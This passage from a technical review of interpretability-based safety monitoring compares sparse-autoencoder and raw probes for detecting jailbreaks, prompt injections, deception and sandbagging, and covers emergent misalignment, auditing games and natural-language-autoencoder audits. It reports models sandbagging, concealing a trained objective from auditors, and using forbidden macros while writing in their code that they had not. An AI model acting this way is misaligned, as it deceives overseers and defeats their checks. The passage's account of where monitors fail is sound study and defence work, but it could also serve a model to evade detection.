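Smith and colleagues think that several of these probably contribute. Better SAEs could fix imprecise or missing concepts, but they would not help if a behaviour is too complex for a few latents. AUROC fell when Smith and colleagues read the signal from reconstructed activations, which suggests that some directions are missing. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026), which uses latents to steer a model rather than to detect attacks, reports that many of the latents it selected in Llama-3.1-8B became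 weaker when a jailbreak surrounded the harmful request. A probe that depends on a handful of such latents could easily miss the attack.

SAEs did help clean the data. In an early version, only the harmless prompts included questions, and the researchers noticed this because one of the best latents responded to question marks. They removed this and other formatting differences before the main comparison. The raw probe would probably have generalised less well without this step, so its score partly reflects the SAE's help. Still, Kantamneni and colleagues found similar dataset flaws without using an SAE, by looking at the ordinary texts that a raw probe scored highest.

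The experiment also couldn't show a meaningful advantage for an SAE probe, because the raw probe already scored 0.999. The study is good evidence that a linear probe can be enough when the training prompts are varied and clean, but it doesn't test whether a dictionary would help where a linear probe fails.

### Leaving out whole datasets

Other studies used shifts that were harder for raw probes. *Do SAE Features Actually Help Detect Jailbreaks?* (Rahman, 2026) introduced SAEGuardBench, a benchmark that compares eight detection methods on six datasets and four models. SAE features did worse than raw activations in every model.

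| Model | AUROC, raw activations | AUROC, SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.949 | 0.712 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.922 | 0.709 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.867 | 0.477 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.000 | 0.949 |

Wider SAEs, other layers and non-linear classifiers did not remove the gap. Rahman attributes it to the reconstruction objective, which discards low-variance directions that separate safe prompts from unsafe ones. Principal component regression can fail in the same way. In an analysis of safety-relevant directions, one component accounted for 13% of the variance in the reconstruction but 58% in the reconstruction error.

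Rahman suggests using a raw probe for detection and an SAE only to explain the prompts it flags. The raw probe had an AUROC of 0.957 on held-out jailbreak datasets. For 98% of harmful prompts, at least one of the ten most active SAE latents had a safety-related description. Such an explanation is useful only if harmless prompts seldom activate the same latents.

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) measured how much the usual way of testing overstates a classifier's performance. The benchmark combines 18 datasets containing 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. It includes jailbreaks, harmful requests and prompt injections, which are instructions an attacker hides in material a model will read, such as an email. Ordinary cross-validation holds out random prompts from every dataset. Fomin also held out one entire dataset at a time and trained the probe on the others.

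| Model | AUROC, random prompts held out | AUROC, whole datasets held out |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

The four probes scored almost equally well in cross-validation, but the probes on the two Qwen models did much worse on unfamiliar datasets. Results on individual datasets varied even more. In one collection of prompt injections, a probe on Llama-3.1-8B detected 98.9% of the attacks, while a probe on the smaller Qwen model detected none.

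Part of the reason is that six of the datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones, so a detector can get the label right just by recognising the dataset. At the same layer of Llama-3.1-8B, a classifier using SAE latents identified the correct dataset for 96.6% of prompts, compared with 86.4% for one using raw activations. This supports Smith and colleagues' suggestion that a dictionary can represent spurious patterns very well. But datasets with only one kind of prompt can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy also fell by 12.5 percentage points on five datasets that contained both kinds.

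Gallifant and colleagues found that SAE features worked better than raw activations for classifying toxic text. Fomin got comparable scores from SAE features on jailbreak data with ordinary cross-validation, but the scores fell by about eight points on an unfamiliar dataset.

With whole datasets held out, the SAE probe on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.838, compared with 0.912 for the raw probe. The SAE probe was more accurate on nine of the 17 test sets but failed badly on a few others. On a large set of mostly prompt injections, its accuracy was 26.1%, compared with 63.1% for the raw probe. On Gemma-3-27B, the SAE probe was more accurate overall, at 76.2% against 68.3%. Accuracy depends partly on where the threshold is set, so this result is weaker evidence than a higher AUROC would be.

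Fomin's AUROC of 0.838 is also far above Rahman's 0.477 for SAE features on the same model. The choice of SAE, layer or data probably accounts for much of the gap that Rahman measured on that model, so its size isn't a good estimate of how much performance is lost in general by using a dictionary.

### Shortcuts among the latents

An SAE probe lets an engineer look for spurious patterns one latent at a time. Fomin did this by checking how much each latent's weight in the probe depended on any one dataset. If w is the weight with all the datasets and wᵢ is the weight without dataset i, the latent's retention is

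r = the smallest value of wᵢ/w over all datasets i

A latent's weight is stable if its retention is near 1, and depends on a single dataset if its retention is near or below 0. Fomin counted latents with a retention below 0.5 as shortcuts, which made up 28% of the 50 most heavily weighted latents for Llama-3.1-8B and 44% for Gemma-3-27B. These shares are sensitive to the cut-off, ranging from 14% to 56% for cut-offs between 0.3 and 0.7.

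Some shortcuts looked like good detectors. One latent was active much more often on malicious prompts than on harmless ones, but it kept only 3% of its weight when a single dataset was left out. An engineer who read the texts that activated it might have found nothing wrong. Readable latents therefore give only limited protection against spurious correlations, since a latent with a sensible description can still be useful only because of a coincidence in the training data.

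Identifying the shortcuts did little to improve the detector. When Fomin removed all 14 from the Llama probe, the AUROC changed by only 0.1 percentage points because other latents carried similar information. Seven standard remedies, such as giving some examples more weight, raised accuracy by 0.7 points at most. Removing the 16 directions that best identified the datasets lowered accuracy by 1.75 points, while removing 16 random directions had almost no effect. The directions that identify a dataset therefore seem to overlap with those that identify an attack, so removing them also makes attacks harder to detect.

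### Difference vectors under shift

A less finely tuned detector may lose less performance on new data. *Geometry-Lite* (Sim and Park, 2026) compared two kinds of supervised detector for unsafe prompts in nine models, using seven public benchmarks. One scored each layer with a difference vector, the other with a logistic probe. Both then combined the layers' scores with a logistic regression.

When the test prompts came from the same benchmarks as the training prompts, the logistic probes averaged an AUROC of 0.954 and the difference vectors averaged 0.911. When the researchers held out a whole benchmark, both averaged 0.889. On the three hardest benchmarks, the separation between classes along the logistic probes' directions fell from 2.8 times the within-class spread in training to 0.85 times on the held-out data. Along the difference vectors, it fell only from 1.06 to 0.95 times.

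One likely reason is that a logistic probe can put large weights on low-variance directions that separate the training prompts almost perfectly, including directions that only identify where the prompts came from. A difference vector doesn't amplify these directions. Difference vectors scored higher than logistic probes on a collection of real users' messages (0.877 versus 0.799), but lower on a set of questions that a model shouldn't answer (0.868 versus 0.933).

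A difference vector can also perform close to chance. Swain and Dutta (2026), in *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations*, found that a fixed refusal vector separated harmless prompts from refused harmful ones with an AUROC of only 0.546 in one model and 0.453 in another. A probe on the active entries of a learned dictionary also did poorly on the same task, scoring 0.668 and 0.421.

### Personal data at Rakuten

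In a commercial project, SAE probes performed better than raw probes on new kinds of data. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) describes a detector for personal data in messages sent to AI agents at Rakuten, a Japanese technology company. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it is reporting on its own product.

The detector reads the activations of Llama 3.1 8B and labels each token as part of a name, address, phone number or email address, or as none of these. To protect users' privacy, the developers trained it only on messages written by a language model, then tested it on real messages in English and Japanese. The real messages varied more in length and format and contained a different mix of personal data.

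SAE probes found more of the personal data in the real messages than probes on raw activations did, and their performance dropped much less between synthetic and real text. Attention probes came closer but still did worse, even after the developers tried many settings and several designs. DeBERTa, a smaller language model that they trained for the task, matched the SAE probes at finding the exact boundaries of each item. It did better when a partial match was enough, but Rakuten put the SAE probes into use.

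Goodfire suggests several reasons why the result differs from earlier studies. The change from synthetic to real text may have been larger than the shifts in those studies. The SAE had 32,768 latents, only eight times the number of activation dimensions, so it may have split concepts less finely than the larger SAEs used elsewhere. The detector had to classify individual tokens instead of whole messages. Much of the text was in Japanese, which Llama 3.1 8B handles less well. On English-only synthetic data, the SAE probes had no advantage.

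The choice of classifier may also have mattered. The developers used a random forest for the SAE latents and XGBoost for the raw activations, because these performed best on each. Both build decision trees that usually test one number at a time. This suits latents better than raw activations, where a concept is typically spread over many numbers.

Phone numbers and addresses are also common in ordinary text, so an SAE has plenty of examples to learn from. The result is good evidence that a dictionary can help with familiar concepts when real examples are unavailable, but much weaker evidence that it can help with deception or sabotage, for which it may lack the right latents.

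### Lies of a different kind

Deception detectors can appear to generalise when the new data closely resemble the training data. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on a small Qwen model's lies about one subject, such as geography, detected lies about other subjects perfectly (AUROC 1.0 for all six combinations of training and test subject). But the lies about every subject followed the same template, so the probe may have learned to recognise the template.

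A harder test is whether probes trained on some kinds of lie can detect others. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained probes on 1,000 examples from a dataset of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, then tested them on four other kinds of lie. The probes used either raw activations or SAE latents from the same layer of Gemma-2-27B. The table gives the AUROC of the logistic probes. For comparison, the last column shows probes trained on half of each test set and tested on the other half. These used raw activations after a follow-up question about whether the model had been deceptive.

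| Lie | Raw activations | SAE latents | Trained on the same kind of lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims by the model about itself | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| Denying knowledge of the user's gender | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.77 |
| Wrong answers given in a harmful context | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| Denying knowledge of a hazardous task | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.79 |

The dictionary did not help, but the raw probes were also close to chance for most of these lies. Probes trained on the same kind of lie did much better in three cases, so the model's activations contained a usable signal that the original probes missed.

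For the denials of hazardous knowledge, the original probes did worse than chance. In another model, Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, the logistic probe's AUROC was 0.13 or 0.14, depending on the layer. Reversing its scores would have raised this to about 0.87, but an engineer would need labelled examples of the new lie to know to reverse them. Moustafa and colleagues think that the model may represent these denials in the opposite way from simple fabrications, and that differences between the datasets probably contributed. In the formatting example above, the difference vector's AUROC similarly falls to 0.16 because a difference between the classes reverses in the new data.

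### Choosing components that transfer

*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026) tested whether a probe would transfer better if it could use only some of the directions in its training data. The researchers averaged activations from layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct over each response. The training data came from role-play scenarios in which the model had an opportunity to lie. After the researchers dropped ambiguous responses, 172 deceptive and 59 honest ones remained.

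The probe was tested in three other situations. In two of them, the model plays a trader who has used insider information. In the first, it writes a report in which it can admit or hide this. In the second, it has already hidden the insider trading and has to answer a direct question about it. The third situation is sandbagging, in which the model follows an instruction to perform badly on some tasks. An ordinary logistic probe had an AUROC of 0.706 on the reports, 0.606 on sandbagging, and 0.874 on the answers to the direct question, where there was little room for improvement.

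The researchers then computed the first 100 principal components of the role-play activations. Probes that used only these components, but were trained on labelled examples of each new situation, reached 0.936 on the reports, 0.950 on the direct question and 0.869 on sandbagging. The components therefore contained the necessary information, and the original probe failed because it weighted them badly.

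To find out which components would transfer, Yoo and Skapars built up a set one component at a time.

1. Start with no components.
2. Try adding each remaining component in turn, and train a probe on the role-play examples using the enlarged set.
3. Keep the component that most improves the AUROC on labelled examples from the new situation.
4. Stop when no component raises the AUROC by more than 0.001.

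They tested the probes on examples not used in the selection. On average, the procedure chose 15 components for the reports, 8 for the direct question and 14 for sandbagging. The probes' weights still came only from the role-play data, but their AUROC rose to 0.929 on the reports and 0.832 on sandbagging, close to the scores of probes trained on the new situations.

Selecting the same number of components by variance worked equally well only for the direct question and did much worse on the other two. Only three of the 13 components that the procedure chose for the reports using all the data were among the 20 largest, but the nine components that mattered most to a probe trained on role-play were all among the 12 largest. This fits the L2 penalty's bias towards high-variance directions, which here seem to have been specific to the role-play scenarios.

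Choosing the components that best separated honest from deceptive responses in the new situation was also unreliable. It did well on the reports but scored below chance on sandbagging. A component can separate the classes in both situations but in opposite directions, in which case a probe with weights from the role-play data would score the new responses the wrong way round.

The step-by-step search needs labels from the new situation, so it gives an upper limit on what selection can achieve but can't be used on unfamiliar data. Yoo and Skapars therefore tried a selection method that used only the role-play data. For each component, they gave the language model GPT-5-mini the eight highest-scoring and eight lowest-scoring examples. They asked it to describe the contrast and to rate from 1 to 10 how useful the component would be for detecting deception elsewhere. They told it to give low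 ratings to components that reflected particular words or phrasing. It rated no component above 6, and the researchers kept the 19 that received a 6 in two separate runs.

| Probe | Reports | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary probe on the full activation | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| 19 components chosen by the language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Components chosen with labels from the new situation | 0.929 | 0.832 |
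| Trained on the new situation | 0.936 | 0.869 |

The language model's choices closed 78% of the gap between the ordinary probe and the label-based selection for the reports, and 25% for sandbagging. They did much better than choosing the 19 components with the largest variance. A probe on the 81 rejected components did worse than one on the 19 selected ones in all three situations.

This is some of the best evidence that directions learned without labels can help a detector on unfamiliar data. It also suggests having someone who understands the behaviour choose which directions the probe may use, and using labels to set the weights. Kantamneni and colleagues gained much less when they had a language model discard irrelevant SAE latents, but their probes used only eight latents to begin with. Yoo and Skapars tested only one model and one source of training data, and detection improved least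 for sandbagging, the situation least like role-play. They also computed 100 components from a few hundred responses, so a larger unlabelled collection might give more reliable directions.

The descriptions may help explain why some components transferred. One component that helped with both the reports and sandbagging contrasted denying or deflecting with giving details, and the language model rated it 6. But the model rated another component that helped in both situations only 3, because the role-play examples made that component look like a contrast between talk of medical leave and talk of project progress.

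## Finding behaviours nobody has labelled

Every detector described so far had a known target. Even an engineer with only three examples of deception knows to look for deception. If nobody has imagined a behaviour, someone has to discover and name it before anyone can label examples and train a probe.

Peng and colleagues base their case for SAEs on the difference between detection and discovery. In detection, a person specifies the concept in advance, for example by asking whether a text mentions dogs, while in discovery they are looking for the concept, for example by asking what popular headlines have in common. The concept they find may be a familiar one, since a researcher can understand surprise without knowing that it predicts clicks. SAE probes have mostly disappointed at detection, but Peng and colleagues argue that this has little bearing on discovery.

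The position paper's main example comes from earlier work by Movva, who co-wrote the paper. Movva and colleagues trained an SAE on numerical representations of headlines, selected the latents that predicted clicks, and had a language model describe them. These descriptions served as hypotheses about what predicts clicks. More of them were statistically significant than with other methods, such as prompting a language model directly, and human raters found them more helpful.

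An unreliable latent does less harm in discovery than in detection. Once researchers have named a concept, they can label texts for it and test it without the latent. A latent that responds to only 5% of deceptive replies would be a poor detector, but it could still help a safety team notice the deception. The team could then collect examples and train a probe.

For a dictionary to reveal a dangerous behaviour in this way, four things have to happen.

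1. The dictionary contains a latent for the behaviour or its cause.
2. Some ranking puts that latent on a list short enough to read.
3. A person or a language model recognises why the latent matters.
4. An experiment confirms that the latent is connected with the behaviour.

The ranking is easier for headlines than for safety because every headline has a click count. A safety team looking for an unknown behaviour has no such number, so it usually compares a model before and after training, or two different models.

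### The persona latents

The best-known success of this kind concerns emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow bad task makes it misbehave much more widely. Betley and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4o gave malicious answers to unrelated questions after training on insecure code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports the same effect after training on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. One model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

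To find the cause, the OpenAI researchers used an SAE with 2.1 million latents that they had trained on GPT-4o's activations on ordinary text. They ran the original and retrained models on 44 prompts that tend to elicit malicious answers and ranked the latents by how much retraining had raised their average activation. They then steered the original model with each of the top 1,000 latents by adding a multiple of the latent's direction to every token's activation. They kept the ten that produced the most malicious answers while leaving at least 90% of answers coherent. Subtracting the same directions from the retrained models' activations made those models less malicious.

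The latent with the strongest effect, which the researchers named the "toxic persona" latent, responds to the speech of morally questionable characters. Several of the others respond to sarcasm, including long passages of sarcastic bad advice. This suggests that GPT-4o had learned to imitate such characters from ordinary text, and that training on bad advice strengthened the imitation because these characters give bad advice. That would explain why the model also did other things that they would do.

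The ten latents ranked between 10th and 573rd by increase in activation, and four were in the top 100. A person reading the first 100 descriptions would therefore have seen the four important ones among 96 others.

The toxic persona latent also gave an early warning. When the researchers mixed good and bad training data, it became noticeably more active with only 5% bad data. The models gave no malicious answers in the standard test until the share of bad data reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. The latent was also more active in a model trained to cheat on coding tasks. That model gave no malicious answers in the standard test, but other tests showed more deception and sabotage of oversight.

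This is strong evidence that a dictionary can reveal the cause of a known behaviour. It is weaker evidence about unknown behaviours, because Wang and colleagues used their knowledge of the behaviour to choose the prompts and to score the steered answers. When they ranked latents on the retraining data instead, the toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents were still in the top 100. But without an evaluation for the behaviour, they did not know how to test which latents mattered. They also call their case relatively straightforward, since the retraining was brief and narrow and the misbehaviour was easy to recognise.

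*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) found similar latents in four open-weight models. Steering with a single latent made an aligned model give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. A search of a million web documents for the latents' likely origins found recurring stories about villains and domination. The dictionaries could represent the cause of a new behaviour because it was a common subject in ordinary text.

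### Rarity and the ranking

Ranking latents by their average change works less well if the change is confined to a few prompts. Suppose that a relevant latent's activation rises by s on a share q of prompts, so its average rise is qs. Suppose also that irrelevant latents change at random, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on each prompt. Over n prompts, their average changes have a standard deviation of 1/√n. To reach the top 100 of 2.1 million latents, the relevant one has to beat all but about 1 in 21,000, which means rising by 3.9 of these standard deviations. An even chance of this requires

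n = (3.9/(qs))²

With s = 5, the numbers are as follows.

| Share of prompts on which the latent rises | Prompts needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 61 |
| 1 in 100 | 6,100 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 61 million |

As with principal components, a change that is ten times rarer requires 100 times as much data. But q is the share of prompts on which the latent rises, which may be much larger than the share on which the model misbehaves. The toxic persona latent rose before any malicious answers appeared in the test. A general change of character may therefore be fairly easy to find even if it rarely causes harmful acts. A model that misbehaves only in response to a secret password could be much harder to detect, because its latents might not change on any other prompt.

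### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one group of researchers gives a model a hidden flaw and others try to find it, which tests the whole process of discovery. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit errors in reward models, the systems that score a chatbot's answers during training. The model read documents about a fictional Oxford study of 52 such errors, including a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. It then learned to act on 47 of them and to conceal its reasons. Three of four teams discovered the hidden objective, using SAEs among other methods.

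People can't play the same game twice, so Anthropic later built AI agents to play it repeatedly. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), a single agent succeeded in 13% of attempts, and a system that combined the findings of many agents succeeded in 42%. Interpretability tools and a search engine for the training data were essential to these successes.

However, the SAE's contribution depended on its training text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, point out that those agents could succeed with an SAE trained on the same documents as the flawed model, but failed with one whose training text did not include the fictional study. The SAE may have been little more than a complicated way to search for incriminating documents. In their own version of the game, an SAE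 trained on general text did not reliably help. It had latents for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but apparently none for the idea of reward-model errors that connected them. One would expect this for a concept that seldom appears in ordinary text.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested a much wider range of flaws. They trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russian interests in policy discussions. They combined two ways of teaching each behaviour with two ways of teaching the model not to confess it, which produced 56 models. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and submitted ten guesses per investigation. An investigation succeeded if any guess was right.

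The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time when it could only chat with the model. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without reading any activations. It used a second language model to write many varied openings for the model to continue as plain text. SAEs gave little benefit for any type of model.

Latents did help in one case, where models criticised proposed AI regulation only when discussing specific laws. For the versions that were easiest to audit, latents for AI governance and criticism of government led the agent to ask about AI policy. Other tools worked better, including an activation oracle, which is a language model trained to answer questions about activations.

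| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful investigations out of 16 |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| SAE | 8 |
| Activation oracle | 14 |
| Plain-text continuation with varied openings | 15 |

In another case, the model's hidden behaviour was to write programs that pass tests by returning the expected answers without solving the problem. The SAE gave the agent a good clue, a latent for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked only general questions about puzzles and code. A more capable agent might have done better. The SAE tool also drew its latents from 50 general prompts, which may not activate the latents for behaviours that appear only in specific situations.

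The researchers had deliberately trained all these behaviours into the models. They warn that behaviours trained in this narrow way may leave clearer traces than flaws that arise by accident, so real audits could be harder.

### Simpler ways to make discoveries

SAEs also have competitors in discovery. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compared how two models answered the same prompts. Its SAE method selected 200 latents and had a language model summarise the differences they suggested. A language-model judge then counted how often each proposed property appeared in each model's answers. The SAE method found larger differences, at lower cost, than two methods that asked a language model to compare pairs of answers. But *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) found that a method using only language models was competitive with an SAE method.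 The advantage of SAEs may therefore depend on how much work goes into the alternative, as it did in the tests of SAE probes.

Finding faults in labelled data is another form of discovery, since nobody knows beforehand what the fault is. One example is the question-mark latent in Smith and colleagues' harmful-request data. Kantamneni and colleagues found wrong labels in CoLA, a collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. In another task, a latent for final punctuation helped separate AI-written texts from human ones, which showed that the two sets ended differently. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni and Engels describe this kind of work as their most promising use of SAEs.

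But reading an ordinary probe's highest-scoring passages revealed most of the same faults, since a probe that relies on final punctuation, for example, gives it high scores. A latent may still be easier to interpret when a probe combines several cues, because the probe's highest-scoring passages could contain all of them at once, making them hard to tell apart. Training a probe also requires labels, so reading its top passages can reveal problems in a deception dataset but not a dangerous model behaviour that nobody has thought to label.

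### Descriptions instead of latents

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) turns an activation into a written description, without a fixed dictionary. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, at Anthropic, build one from two copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description of it. The second, the reconstructor, is trained to rebuild the activation from that description.

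1. Another language model summarises passages of text. The verbalizer learns to produce each summary from the activation at the end of the passage, and the reconstructor learns to do the reverse.
2. The verbalizer writes descriptions of new activations, and the reconstructor rebuilds an activation ĥ from each description.
3. Reinforcement learning makes the verbalizer more likely to write descriptions that give a small squared error, ‖h − ĥ‖², where h is the original activation. A penalty discourages it from drifting too far from readable language.
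4. The reconstructor also adjusts its weights to reduce the error, and steps 2 to 4 repeat.

The summaries are necessary because the squared error doesn't reward readable text. In early experiments without them, some verbalizers produced gibberish that the reconstructor could still use to rebuild the activation. After the first step, the descriptions typically explain 30% to 40% of the variance in the activations. By the end of training they explain 60% to 80%.

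An NLA has the same objective as an SAE, so training it also does little to preserve low-variance signals. But the verbalizer is a language model, so it can describe a concept without learning a separate latent for it.

This helped in the auditing game. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained an NLA on general text that didn't include the fictional Oxford study. Its descriptions still referred to reward-model errors, and sometimes named the study. Agents that used the NLA could find the root cause without any training data. The researchers had built the verbalizer from the flawed model, which had already been trained on text about the study. They think NLA training drew out what the model had learned from that text.

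The result depended on the layer. An NLA trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model mentioned individual habits but not reward-model errors. When the agents could search the part of the training data that contained the fictional study, they often found it almost immediately, and the NLA gave no further benefit.

### What the descriptions revealed

Anthropic used NLAs to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. An early version sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. In one conversation, the descriptions referred to Russian well before the model replied, and even before the user mentioned vodka. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in the original language, and they searched for such examples and found them. They had noticed the behaviour by reading the model's replies, but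 the NLA gave them a possible cause to check independently.

A similar audit of Claude Mythos Preview found signs of concealment. The model was told to complete a task without macros, a kind of programming shortcut. It used one anyway and added a line to its code stating that it had not. The NLA descriptions referred to misleading a grader, although the model wrote nothing about doing so.

The researchers also looked for signs of test awareness in Opus 4.6. They generated descriptions for 50 random tokens in each response and flagged the response if any description indicated such awareness. They flagged more than 5% of responses in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of these the written responses never mentioned a test. They flagged only two of 50 ordinary coding conversations, both about designing evaluations. Making test prompts more realistic tended to reduce the number of flags, as expected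 if the measure tracks awareness.

Sampling only 50 tokens can miss a brief thought. If 1% of a response's tokens carry the signal, the chance of missing all of them is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%. In a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the NLA flagged fewer responses than the model's own written remarks did.

### False descriptions and uncertain causes

NLA descriptions contain many false statements. For example, one description generated from a passage about Korean historical records named a source that the passage didn't mention. Statements about the general subject were more reliable than specific details, and statements that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. The rate of false statements did not fall much as training continued, even though the reconstructions improved.

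Researchers can check a description against the text the model read, but they can't look up what the model believed. They therefore can't use the error rate for statements about the text to estimate how often statements about deception or intent are wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that the verbalizer might make its own inferences from an activation and describe thoughts the original model never had.

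Even a correct description may not explain the behaviour. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested whether SAEs, NLAs and activation oracles help predict what drives a model's actions. They collected thousands of unexpected behaviours, such as a coding error that seemed to result from misleading parameter names. For each, they edited the prompt in several ways and measured how often the behaviour still occurred. A Claude Opus 4.8 agent then read the original conversation and estimated whether a particular edit would change the behaviour.

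Agents that read the conversation and could use one of the three tools predicted no better than an agent that only read the conversation. This held for two target models and three families of predictor model. The tools usually described both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never how one led to the other. In the coding example, the NLA gave a useful clue, but in other cases its output was misleading.

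Most of these behaviours were simple and visible in the conversation, so the test may underestimate how much the tools help with concealed reasoning. Karvonen and colleagues still recommend treating causal claims based on such tools as only suggestive until an experiment confirms them. Wang and colleagues' steering experiments are a good example of such a check. Monitoring is easier because it only requires a description that reliably accompanies the behaviour, whether or not it identifies the cause.

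### From audits to monitors

An NLA takes too much compute to run on everything a model writes. It produces about 500 tokens of description for each activation, so describing every token of a 1,000-token reply would take about half a million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token in a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. Probes and SAE latents need far less compute.

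Anthropic has begun to build production monitors using tools that translate activations into text, though Lindsey's team does not yet consider these monitors reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Lindsey explains in the December 2026 update that the company's interpretability team is moving away from its long-term aim of fully explaining how models work, towards safety research that can have an effect within about 18 months. One reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has likewise reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

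## Alarms for departures from normal activity

The detectors described so far depend on labelled examples of a behaviour or on someone recognising a suspicious latent. A detector can instead model a system's normal activity and raise an alarm when activity departs from it, so it could in principle catch a behaviour that nobody has imagined. Chemical engineers have monitored plants this way for decades, and researchers have recently tried it on language models.

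### Two distances from normal operation

A chemical plant may record hundreds of temperatures, pressures and flow rates every few seconds. Kourti and MacGregor (1995), in *Process analysis, monitoring and diagnosis, using multivariate projection methods*, point out that only a few underlying events drive a process at any time, so these readings overlap heavily. Their method fits principal components to readings from a period of normal operation and keeps the first A of them. It then calculates two numbers for each new set of readings x:

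T² = t₁²/v₁ + t₂²/v₂ + … + t_A²/v_A

Q = (x₁ − x̂₁)² + (x₂ − x̂₂)² + …

Here tₖ is the score on component k, vₖ is the variance of that score in normal operation, and x̂ is the reconstruction of x from the A components. Hotelling's T² measures how unusual the readings are along the components the engineer kept. Q, the squared reconstruction error, measures how much of the readings those components leave out.

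The air temperature and dew point from the earlier example can serve as the readings from a simple plant. Their sum accounts for 99% of the variance and their difference for 1%. If the engineer keeps only the sum and the readings follow a bell curve, 99% of normal days have a T² below 6.6, and 99% have a Q below 0.13.

| Standardised air temperature and dew point | T² | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day (1.1, 0.9) | 1.0 | 0.02 |
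| Extremely hot and humid day (3.5, 3.5) | 12.4 | 0 |
| Faulty dew-point sensor (0.5, −0.5) | 0 | 0.5 |

Both readings in the last row are only half a standard deviation from their means, so a separate alarm on each instrument would not go off. T² is zero, lower than on the ordinary day. But Q, which measures the discarded difference between the two temperatures, is almost four times its limit, because they hardly ever move this far apart. Discarding that same difference ruined the forecast of cloud height.

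If the engineer kept both components, T² would become the squared Mahalanobis distance from the mean, and the fault would score 0.5/0.02 = 25. Kourti and MacGregor advise against keeping every component when there are many overlapping measurements, because the smallest components are then mostly noise and dividing by their tiny variances makes negligible deviations trigger alarms. They recommend T² for the large components and Q for everything else, since a completely new kind of event is likely to move the readings away from the components fitted to past data.

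### The next adulterant

Food chemists have a similar problem when they check whether a product matches its label. They often train a discriminant model, such as PLS discriminant analysis, on authentic and adulterated samples. Rodionova, Titova and Pomerantsev (2016) argue in *Discriminant analysis is an inappropriate method of authentication* that such models are unsuitable because they can't properly classify a sample that belongs to none of their predefined classes.

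Suppose a chemist takes two measurements of honey. Authentic samples centre on (0, 0), samples containing a known syrup centre on (4, 0), and each measurement has a variance of 1 within each group. A discriminant model that separates the two groups rejects anything above 2 on the first measurement. A model of authentic honey alone rejects anything more than 3.03 from (0, 0), a threshold that accepts 99% of authentic samples.

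| Sample | Position | Discriminant model | Model of authentic honey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known syrup | (4, 0) | rejects | rejects |
| A smaller amount of the known syrup | (2.5, 0) | rejects | accepts |
| New adulterant | (0, 6) | accepts | rejects |
| Another new adulterant | (−5, 0) | accepts | rejects |

The discriminant model is more confident about the last sample than about typical authentic honey, because that sample is even further from the syrup.

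Rodionova and colleagues compare PLS discriminant analysis with a form of SIMCA, which stands for soft independent modelling of class analogy. SIMCA fits separate principal components to each class, using only that class's samples. A new sample can therefore fit one class, several or none. The data-driven version, DD-SIMCA, combines the two distances used in process monitoring:

f = N₁(T²/T₀²) + N₂(Q/Q₀)

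T₀² and Q₀ are the average values for authentic samples. N₁ and N₂ are degrees of freedom estimated from the same samples, and the limit for f comes from a chi-squared distribution with N₁ + N₂ degrees of freedom. In the temperature example, N₁ and N₂ are both 1, f is T² + Q/0.02, and the 99% limit is 9.2. The value of f is 2.0 for the ordinary day, 12.4 for the hot day and 25 for the faulty sensor.

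There is still a case for discriminant models. They can be more sensitive to a known adulterant, as the second row of the honey table shows, because chemists can use examples of it to set the boundary. If sellers nearly always use the same few syrups, this sensitivity may matter more than catching a new one. A chemist can also add a distance check to a discriminant model so that it rejects samples unlike any class. A model of authentic honey needs representative samples too, since it may otherwise reject genuine honey from an unfamiliar flower.

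### Distance in thousands of dimensions

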